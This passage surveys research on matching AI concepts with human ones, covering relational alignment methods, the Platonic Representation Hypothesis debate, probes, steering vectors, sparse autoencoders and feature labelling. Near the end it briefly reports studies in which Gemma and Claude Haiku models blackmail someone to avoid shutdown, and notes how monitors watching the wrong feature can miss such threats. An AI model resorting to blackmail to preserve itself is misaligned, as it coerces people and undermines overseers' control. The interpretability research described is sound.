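The averages show a weaker divide between concrete words and abstract or cultural ones than Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe. They report that the best networks match people on concrete words but not on the others. Networks do well on plants and minerals and badly on pop culture, but the classic networks failed twice as often as people on food, and MobileCLIP did better than people on subjective words. The test is also more lenient where people disagree, because their answers then cover more of the board. In a stricter test, which compared each network's five best matches with the whole spread of human answers, failure rates were much higher everywhere,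 and five of the six network families did worse on food than on subjective words.

For bananas, pumpkins and pigs, the networks chose much the same idealised colours as people. But for "apple", "toad" and "rage", their most common choice was a single greyish-blue square. Many networks seem to fall back on a default when a word has no strong link to a colour. Given numbers, nonsense words and random letters, 45 of the 162 mostly chose that same square, and another 44 kept choosing some other colour. A network that defaults to blue will therefore get "winter" right even if it has learned nothing about winter.

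Some of the human answers depended on local culture. Real tractors are often red or green, but the participants, who were mostly young Spanish speakers, overwhelmingly chose yellow because a popular Spanish song is about a yellow tractor. "Submarine" divided people between blue and the yellow of the Beatles song. A network that chose red for "tractor" would count as a failure here but might match people in another country well.

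## Matching concepts by their pattern of relations

Researchers who compare people with models usually know which items correspond, because they give both the same pictures or words. With an unfamiliar AI, they might find internal states that it uses as concepts, and measure how similar those states are, without knowing what any of them represents. But if two minds arrange their concepts similarly, researchers may be able to match the concepts from the arrangement alone.

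### Four animals and 24 pairings

Suppose a person has concepts of a cat, a dog, a trout and a wolf, and a machine has four unidentified states called P, Q, R and S. The table gives invented distances between pairs of concepts and between pairs of states, with larger numbers for pairs that are less alike. Both lists of pairs are in alphabetical order, so two pairs appearing in the same row doesn't mean that they correspond.

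| Person's pair | Distance | Machine's pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | P, Q | 9 |
| cat, trout | 7 | P, R | 2 |
| cat, wolf | 5 | P, S | 5 |
| dog, trout | 8 | Q, R | 8 |
| dog, wolf | 2 | Q, S | 6 |
| trout, wolf | 9 | R, S | 4 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the animals with the states. The mismatch of a pairing is the sum of six squared differences, one for each pair of animals, between the person's distance and the machine's. If the dog is R, the wolf P, the cat S and the trout Q, four of the distances agree exactly. The other two differ by 1 (3 against 4 for the cat and the dog, and 7 against 6 for the cat and the trout), so the mismatch is 2.

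That is the lowest of the 24. Swapping the dog and the wolf gives 8, and the other four pairings that match the trout with Q give between 18 and 26. The remaining 18 all give at least 60. So the trout is easy to identify because it is far from everything else, while the dog and the wolf are easier to confuse.

Now suppose the person puts the dog and the wolf at the same distance from the cat, 4, and at the same distance from the trout, 8, and that the machine does the same with R and P. The mismatch is then 1 whether the dog is matched with R or P, and no amount of computation can break the tie. De Blanc's robot had the same problem with its two identical-looking rooms.

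A small disagreement can be worse than a tie, because it can make the method clearly favor the wrong pairing. If the wolf is 5 from the cat for the person, and the dog is 5 from the cat for the machine, the correct pairing has a mismatch of 3 and the wrong one a mismatch of 1.

### An algorithm that answers a philosophical objection

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, developed the idea in response to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. On many theories, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Fodor and Lepore objected that no two people have all the same beliefs, so these theories might imply that no two people ever share a concept. Fodor added that it doesn't help to say their concepts are similar, because to count how many beliefs two people share about George Washington,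 we must already know when two beliefs are the same.

Goldstone and Rogosky reply that people's concepts need to correspond but don't have to be identical. John may think that mushrooms grow from seeds while Joan knows that they grow from spores. His concept of a mushroom can still have the same place among his concepts as Joan's does among her own.

Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, starts with two tables of distances and gives every possible pair a strength between 0 and 1, initially about 0.5. In each round, a pair gets stronger if it fits with other strong pairs. In the animal example, pairing the wolf with P gives full support to pairing the dog with R, because both distances are 2. Pairing the cat with P gives less support, e⁻¹ or 0.37, because the distances are 3 and 2. Rival pairs, such as the dog with S, weaken the pairing of the dog with R. After several thousand rounds, the algorithm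 accepts the pairs with a strength above 0.55.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested this on random points in a plane and a copy with slightly altered positions. With alterations of about 0.3 percent, the algorithm matched every point correctly less than half the time when there were three points, but 74 percent of the time with five and 92 percent with fifteen. Accuracy rose even though there are more than a trillion ways to pair fifteen points, because each added point gave the algorithm one more distance by which to recognise each of the others. The algorithm could even distinguish two points with the same list of distances, because those distances led to different neighbours.

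However, when the alterations doubled to 0.6 percent, it matched all fifteen points only 17 percent of the time. Two people's concepts probably differ by more than that, so the experiment shows only that relations can in principle be enough to match concepts.

At the higher level of noise, the algorithm matched 31 percent of the fifteen points on average. Giving it one correct pair raised the average far above 35.6 percent, the most it could have reached if the hint had helped only with that pair. The improvement was larger because each correct pair helps to identify others.

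ABSURDIST can also leave a concept unmatched. Suppose Joan and John both have concepts of a mushroom, a fungus and spores, but only Joan has a concept of a truffle and only John has one of a morel. In a test with this structure, the algorithm matched the three shared concepts and left the other two unmatched. A search for alien concepts would need a method that can do this, because a method that had to match every concept would give an alien concept the name of a human one.

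### Words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) looked for the same kind of pattern in real data. They built three separate spaces of concepts, one each from web text, photographs and sound recordings. In each space, concepts that tend to occur in similar contexts are close together. They then took many possible pairings of the concepts in two spaces and checked whether the more accurate pairings also made the two spaces' similarity matrices agree better.

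For text and photographs, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.16 with ten concepts. It rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. When there were few concepts, many wrong pairings produced better agreement than the correct one. Adding sound as a third space reduced this problem. Choosing the words that children learn earliest also reduced it, which may help to explain how children learn so many words with so little teaching.

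Roads and Love present this as a way to deal with Quine's "gavagai" problem. A child who hears the word could work out its meaning partly from its place among other words. This would help rule out the rabbit's ears or the grass it is eating, since these have different relations to other things. It wouldn't rule out "undetached rabbit part", which has almost the same relations to everything else as "rabbit" does. The same problem arises with the dog and the wolf when both are equally far from the other animals.

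Some wrong pairings are also much easier to detect than others. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the agreement by 1.31 percent on average. Swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16 percent. When the method makes a mistake, it therefore tends to confuse similar concepts, which it has little information to tell apart.

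Most of the analysis used photographs that people had already labelled, so human categories helped shape the space of images. The study also tested whether a correct pairing would stand out, which is easier than finding one. There are about 10⁶¹⁴ ways to pair 300 concepts, too many to try.

### Gromov–Wasserstein matching

Gromov–Wasserstein matching makes the search manageable by allowing partial pairings, which a program can improve gradually.

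1. Make a table of distances for each system, *D* for the person and *D′* for the machine.
2. Start with a random plan Γ, in which the entry Γᵢₖ is the share of the person's concept *i* that goes to the machine's concept *k*. With *n* concepts on each side, every row and every column of the plan must add up to 1/*n*.
3. Calculate the mismatch, which is the sum of (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. It is low when concepts that are close together for the person go to concepts that are close together for the machine.
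4. Adjust the plan to reduce the mismatch. An extra term favours plans that divide each concept among several candidates, so that the program is less likely to settle on a bad answer too early.
5. Repeat this from many random starting plans, and keep the result with the lowest mismatch.
6. Only then look at the labels. The matching rate is the percentage of concepts whose largest share went to the right counterpart.

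For the four animals, the correct plan gives a share of 1/4 to each correct pair. Its mismatch is 2 × 2/16 = 0.25, because the formula counts every pair of animals twice. Swapping the dog and the wolf raises the mismatch to 1. Because of the rule about rows and columns, this version of the method must match every concept, whereas ABSURDIST can leave an alien concept unmatched.

### Colours match well and objects poorly

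In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 93 colours. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked, and averaged the ratings within each group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from codes giving the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour. The researchers also calculated the distances between colours with two standard formulas. RGB uses those amounts directly, and LAB adjusts them to follow human vision more closely.

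The table compares each set of distances with those of people with typical colour vision. Guessing would match about 1 percent of the colours.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

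The LAB formula had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4, but it matched only 4 of the 93 colours, while GPT-4 matched 85. A formula can get a good correlation by putting reds near other reds, without placing any particular red correctly. GPT-4 was probably not just calculating distances from the colour codes, since the RGB formula does that and matched only 5. A version of GPT-4 that was given the colours as pictures did nearly as well.

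GPT-4's ratings match those of people with typical vision much better than colour-blind people's ratings do. The method matched only one colour between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group, as many as guessing would. An AI's concepts can therefore match those of the majority but not those of a minority.

But colour-blind people can usually talk about coloured things with everyone else, because they share a language and can point to the same traffic light. A low matching rate means that relations alone aren't enough to translate between two minds' concepts, but there may be other ways to do it.

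Everyday objects are harder to match. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, compared 27 image networks with people's odd-one-out judgements on the 1,854 objects in THINGS. They counted how often the method matched an object with itself, and how often it at least matched it with one in the same broad category, such as food or vehicles. The table gives typical correlations, and matching rates for the best networks of each type.

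| What the network learned from | Correlation | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Pictures with category labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Pictures alone | about 0.4 | chance | chance, about 15% |

The last two types had similar correlations with people, but only the networks trained with labels could be matched at all. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for learning detailed, human-like distinctions. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference. One of the best CLIP networks learned from about 12 million captioned pictures, while a network that learned from a billion pictures without captions could be matched no better than chance.

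The networks trained on pictures alone sorted objects into human-like clusters about as well as those trained with labels, but the method couldn't determine which cluster was which. An AI might therefore have a human-like category of animals that nobody could identify from its relations to the other categories.

Even the successes depended partly on luck in the search. Many networks trained with labels or captions scored at chance when Takahashi and colleagues kept the plan with the lowest mismatch. Most reached about 10 percent only when they used the labels to choose the best of 500 plans, which nobody could do with an AI whose concepts were unknown.

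### Translating between models without paired examples

Relations are more useful when there are millions of items. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use embeddings to find relevant documents. Two embedding models often give the same passage completely different lists, so we can't directly compare one model's embeddings with the other's.

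In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's. They trained it on a million embeddings from each model, using different passages for each, so the training data contained no matching pairs, even unlabelled ones.

The translator converts embeddings from both models into a shared intermediate form, and from there into either model's format. Its training has several aims:

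- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from real embeddings. A similar check applies to the intermediate form.
- Converting an embedding to the intermediate form and back should restore the original.
- Translating it into the other model's format and back should restore it too.
- Passages should stay as close together or as far apart as they were before translation.

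In one test, the full method was 91 percent accurate. Its accuracy fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the last aim, the round trip between models, or the check on the intermediate form.

To measure accuracy, the researchers translated the embeddings of 65,536 new passages in batches of 8,192 and counted how often the result was closer to the right embedding than to any other in its batch. This happened 82 to 100 percent of the time for models built on different underlying networks, while simpler methods did no better than guessing. Models built on the same type of network were usually compatible without a translator, so those pairs are weaker evidence.

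The translator had learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, its accuracy between different types of model ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Between text models and CLIP, which also learned from pictures, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81 percent with 50,000 embeddings from the first model, but only 1 percent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers repeated it several times and kept the best result.

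When the translation works, it preserves much of the meaning. With some pairs of models, existing tools could recover information from as many as 80 percent of 50 sampled company emails, using only their translated embeddings. This is a security risk for anyone who assumes that a stolen database of embeddings would be unreadable.

This is strong evidence that relations can be enough to translate between large systems. But all these models learned from human text, and their developers trained them for much the same purpose. And the translator turns one model's numbers into another's, so it helps people only if they already have tools for reading the second model.

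### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues see their result as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis predicts that neural networks will come to represent the world in the same way as they grow and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. It is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same animal.

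The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns how whole networks arrange their inputs. Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect convergence. The most basic is that all the data come from one world, so any model that predicts them well enough must capture its structure. Few representations work well for many different tasks, so models that can do more of them have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple ones.

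Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. If three of those captions belonged to those ten pictures, the score was 0.3. The overall score was the average for all 1,024 items, and guessing would give about 0.01. More capable language models tended to match vision models more closely.

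### Scores that grow with the model

In 2026, three papers disputed what this evidence shows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Larger models usually have longer activations, and many measures give a positive score even to random lists of numbers if the lists are long enough. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 30-layer model with a 40-layer model this way gives 1,200 chances to get a high score by accident.

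The paper corrects for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then recalculating the score, including the search for the best layers. It repeats this many times and finds the level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.20 and the real score is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence disappeared from measures that use all the similarities or distances between items. The correlation between one common measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for a measure of shared neighbours it stayed at about 0.85. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other but not about how far apart they are.

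### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Which items count as neighbours depends on what else is in the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that among only 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may not be very similar to it. Two models can then agree because the collection contains no better match. In a collection of millions, the vision model might match the car with another photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car, so the two differ even though both matches are good.

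Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with one vision model and one language model. With 1,024 items, the score was 0.135, so even in the original setting the models shared only one or two of every ten neighbours. With 15 million items, it fell to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Some decline is expected because picking the same ten items out of 15 million is a much harder test. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the further decline seems to come from differences between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of each collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. The models agree about broad groups, which is what comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 already tested.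 This also weakens the claim that models converge on local neighbourhoods, because the evidence for it came from the same small collection.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left out too much by using Gemini to write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet. Longer descriptions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. By one measure, agreement between a vision model and a language model was then only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. When the researchers compared only pictures within the same category, the figure was 77 to 85 percent, so the models' finer distinctions are substantially related.

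The trend for more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also become less clear. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with the vision model levelled off even as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests kept rising. On some of the language tests that Huh and colleagues had used, the original trend partly continued.

### Relations without distances

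*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison between counting shared neighbours and using other measures mixed up two differences. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. Either difference could explain why the trend survived for shared neighbours but not for those measures.

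To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links the two models shared. In the animal example, the person's links join the dog to the wolf, the dog to the cat, and the cat to the trout. The machine's links join the same pairs, so the two systems share all three links, although two differ in length.

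You et al. calculated this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same correction for size. Every pair shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. Models therefore converge on some global relations as well as local ones.

They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. After adjusting for each model's overall scale, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer, raised to the power 1/*τ*. For the dog and the cat, whose distances are 3 and 4, the weight is 0.75 when *τ* is 1 and 0.06 when *τ* is 0.1. Across the real models, the average score kept 83 percent of its original value when *τ* was 1, 35 percent when it was 0.1 and less than 6 percent when it was 0.01.

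A stricter test was bound to lower the score, and the last of these tests is extremely strict, since a 1 percent difference in length removes nearly two-thirds of a link's weight. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Distances therefore converge much less than relations do. However, You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items as the original study, so the links may reflect only broad groups, as Koepke and colleagues argue is the case for neighbours.

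Gromov–Wasserstein matching compares the distances between items, which match least well across models. A method that used only the order of those distances, or only which items are neighbours, might work better between systems that learned from different kinds of data.

### What this means for matching an AI with people

Even if separately trained models converge, they may not converge on human concepts, and an AI with very different training may not converge with them. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the labels that these models learn from, so the models may agree because they share a human source. That source makes present systems easier to match with people, and probably helps to explain why GPT-4 did so well on colours. It also means that their agreement is weak evidence about the concepts of an AI that learned mostly from its own experiments. Of the trained networks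 that Takahashi and colleagues tested, those that learned from pictures alone had the least human guidance, and the method couldn't match them with people.

Even a perfect match of relations would not settle what the concepts are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give an example based on Fodor's work. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, but also to a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs and be wrong about the horse, or represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and be right in both cases. Similarity scores can't distinguish these two possibilities, so Landau and Keren, like Chalmers, look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

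The limits on fine detail are a more practical problem. People who want an AI to respect consent need it to distinguish a patient who agrees from one who gives in. Agreeing and giving in have similar relations to doctors, forms and operations, so swapping them would barely change the mismatch, just as swapping a pear and an apple barely did. A matching method could therefore confuse the two even if it matched nearly every other concept correctly.

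Researchers rarely have to rely on relations alone, though. Present AI systems use human words, and people can show them labelled examples of consent and compliance. As the experiment with fifteen points showed, even one reliable pair can help identify many others. Researchers can then use the relations to check the labels. If an AI's state responds to the word "consent" but the state's closest neighbours are all about obedience, the label is probably misleading.

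## Finding human concepts inside a model

Matching two sets of concepts by their relations assumes that someone has picked out the machine's concepts, and in a real network, picking them out is most of the work. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, usually start from a human concept and look for a pattern of activations that corresponds to it. If they say that the model has the concept, we can ask whether the pattern carries information about the concept, whether the label describes what the pattern tracks, and whether the model uses the pattern.

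A claim can fail on any one of these points and pass on the other two. Suppose researchers claim to have found the concept of consent in a language model that is given transcripts of medical consultations and outputs whether an operation may go ahead.

A vector that changes a model's output may not carry information about the concept it is named for. Adding a certain vector to the activations might make the model write that every patient agreed, so "consent" would be a fair name for the effect. But if ordinary activations look the same along that vector whether patients agreed or refused, nobody can use it to tell the two apart.

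The label given to a pattern could be wrong even if the pattern separates nearly all willing patients from unwilling ones and the model relies on it. The pattern might instead track whether the patient signed a form, and the error would show only when the two differ, as when an unwilling patient signs out of fear.

Or the model might not use the pattern. It could represent consent accurately and still approve whatever the surgeon recommends, in which case erasing the pattern would not change its decisions.

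### Probes

A probe tests whether the information is there.

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, and label them.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activation *h* at one layer.
3. Fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for texts with the concept and negative for the others. The probe converts the score *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
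4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

If *h* is (3, 1), *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −4, the score is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, and the probe gives the concept a probability of 73 percent.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a more elaborate version to detect hallucinations, statements that a language model has made up. They trained a probe on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, combined the results, and replaced the straight-line rule in step 3 with a more flexible classifier. A program fits the classifier, finds which small changes to an activation would alter its answer most, gives those directions more weight, and fits it again. After several rounds, the most influential direction becomes the concept vector.

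On one set of questions and answers, this method was right 93.8 percent of the time. An ordinary linear probe on the best single layer scored 92.0 percent, so the refinements added little there. When the researchers asked Llama directly whether an answer contained a hallucination, it was right only 60.0 percent of the time, and the much larger GPT-4o was right 65.2 percent of the time. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers the question.

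Some of that gap may exist simply because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples in the same dataset, so they could pick up anything that marks the dataset's made-up answers, such as their style. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied the directions learned from these questions to a more general set of answers, the best probe scored 84.6 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for asking Llama.

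A probe can also do well on new examples from its own dataset and be nearly meaningless elsewhere. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a lasting record of how a speaker feels. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, using dialogues in which speakers showed their feelings, hid them or talked about something else. On new dialogues in which the speaker hid an emotion, the probe was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data. Holmov and colleagues similarly found that probes that learned about users from explicit statements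 did badly on natural conversations.

### Directions from contrasting examples

Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a classifier by subtracting one average from another, as Holmov and colleagues did for gender. The version in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also scales the difference to a length of 1. If transcripts with consent average (6, 2) and those without it average (2, 2), the difference is (4, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares this approach with four other ways to get a vector from the same kind of data, including the weights of a linear probe and the flexible method that Beaglehole and colleagues used.

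The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts share and keeps every difference between them. If the consenting patients also tended to sign forms, the direction will mix consent with signatures. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to limit this when they looked for emotions in Claude.

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all.
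3. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then averaged over all the stories for one emotion.
4. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They recorded activations on unemotional text, found the directions that explained half of the variation there, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

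To check that the emotion vectors also activated on other text, the researchers wrote requests that implied an emotion without naming it. A message about a daughter's first steps activated the "happy" vector, and one about an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment activated the "desperate" vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text and for predicting what comes next. They don't represent the user's feelings or a lasting mood of the chatbot. In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of "terrified" in the later layers, though the user was still cheerful. The right label for a vector also depends on the layer. In early layers, "happy" was active for someone who was *not* feeling happy, because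 it responded to the word. By the late layers, the activation had dropped almost to zero.

To find out whether Claude uses the vectors, the researchers had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and avoid those that activated the "hostile" one. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a preference of about 77 percent. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well that vector predicted Claude's ordinary choices. Each added vector was half as large as a typical activation, which could have disrupted the model, but disruption alone would not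 produce that correlation.

The vectors also relate to one another much as human emotions do. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with pleasantness (0.81), and the next correlated with intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler program might recover the same arrangement from the emotion words alone.

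*Gemotions*, an outside replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, also found a direction corresponding to pleasantness. The next direction separated spiteful emotions from peaceful ones and didn't clearly correspond to intensity. Its evidence that the model uses these concepts is also weaker. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, it did so in 86 percent of 100 trials without steering. The rate was 82 percent with "calm" added and 91 percent with it subtracted. Both differences fit the expected pattern, but differences of 4 or 5 points in 100 trials could easily be due to chance.

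Researchers have found vectors for many concepts besides emotions. Beaglehole and colleagues found that as few as 64 labelled prompts could be enough to find the vector for one concept, and used their vectors to make models write in other human languages, in programming languages and in Shakespearean English. They could also combine vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in verse. In the version of this work published in *Science* in February 2026, they extracted vectors for 512 concepts and steered models with them.

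### When steering fails

Steering works on average for many behaviours but is often unreliable in particular cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Earlier research had shown that the same vector could have a large effect on one question, no effect on another, and the opposite of the intended effect on a third. Some behaviours hardly responded. Strong steering can also make a model's writing worse, and a vector may stop working when the prompt changes.

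Braun looked for the reason in the examples used to make each vector. To make a vector, one subtracts the activation for one answer from the activation for the other on each question, then averages the differences across questions. Suppose two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0). It points in the same direction as before, but its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.32, so it poorly describes the change in either example.

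Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose examples agreed in this way, and for those where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model might represent it in a more complicated form.

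Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well. So a vector that makes a model more agreeable may not be the model's only representation of agreeableness, or even the main one.

Adding a vector also shows only that the model can respond to a pattern, which it might never produce by itself. To test whether the model relies on a pattern in ordinary use, it's better to find cases where the pattern is already active, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

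### Overlapping concepts and sparse autoencoders

Probes and contrasting examples require researchers to choose a concept in advance. To discover other concepts, they need a way to divide an activation into parts. The obvious parts are neurons, the single units of a network, each of which has one value at a time. But early studies found many "polysemantic" neurons, which seemed to have several unrelated meanings. The best-known one, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

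The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A concept is measured by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results, with a negative total counted as zero. When only A is present, the measurements for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel out. This therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. It also means that all three concepts affect the first neuron.

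A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this overlap.

1. Record the model's activations on a large amount of text.
2. An encoder turns each activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative.
3. A decoder gives each feature a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

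The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few of them, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with two neurons, the loss is lowest when A, B and C each have their own feature, because most activations then need only one feature.

These methods raised high hopes in 2023, but later results were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how teams that mapped the same model reported different features. A feature that seemed to represent God could turn out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page about the field's disputes, points out that sparse autoencoders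 also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect concepts and steer models.

If two autoencoders divide the same activations differently, at least one of them is not simply revealing the model's own categories. Both might still be useful, just as a road map and a soil map can both be accurate about the same county. But the fact that an autoencoder found a feature is not enough to show that the feature is a unit of the model's thinking.

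### Writing labels and testing them

An autoencoder's features come without names, and there can be far too many for people to label. Researchers therefore have language models do it.

1. A program finds the passages in which the feature is most active.
2. It also lists the output tokens that the feature most directly makes more likely.
3. A language model reads one or both lists and writes a short description.
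4. To test the description, a language model that sees nothing else predicts how active the feature will be at each token of some passages. The closer the predictions are to the real values, the better the score.

OpenAI used this kind of test on single neurons in 2023. It measures whether a label describes when a feature is active, which can be quite different from what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active at the same word. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that also describes how features at one layer affect later ones. Both features were most active in passages about green and made words for green more likely, so an automatic labeller would probably have called them both "green".

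But suppressing one of them changed the answer from green to red, and suppressing the other did not change it. The researchers looked at which later features each one affected. The first affected features for naming colours in various languages and in computer code, including one for saying the word "green". The second mostly affected features for hexadecimal colour codes, in which green is 00FF00. So they asked for the hexadecimal value of green instead, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue.

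The second feature carried information about green even when the model was answering the question about grass, but the model didn't use it for that answer. The label "green" was too broad. A better label helped the researchers find a question for which the model did use the feature.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

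| What the ranking model was given | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages where the feature is most active | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| The passages and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

So the information researchers usually use to label features was hardly better than guessing at showing which feature the model was using. The test covered few groups, and the researchers had picked features that looked alike, so the usual labels are probably more helpful in general. But auditors often have to choose between features that look alike. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one feature made the model blackmail. Strengthening the others didn't, and their connections suggested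 that they were about discussing desperation. A monitor that watched the wrong feature could flag text that only discusses desperation, such as a novel, and miss a real threat.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

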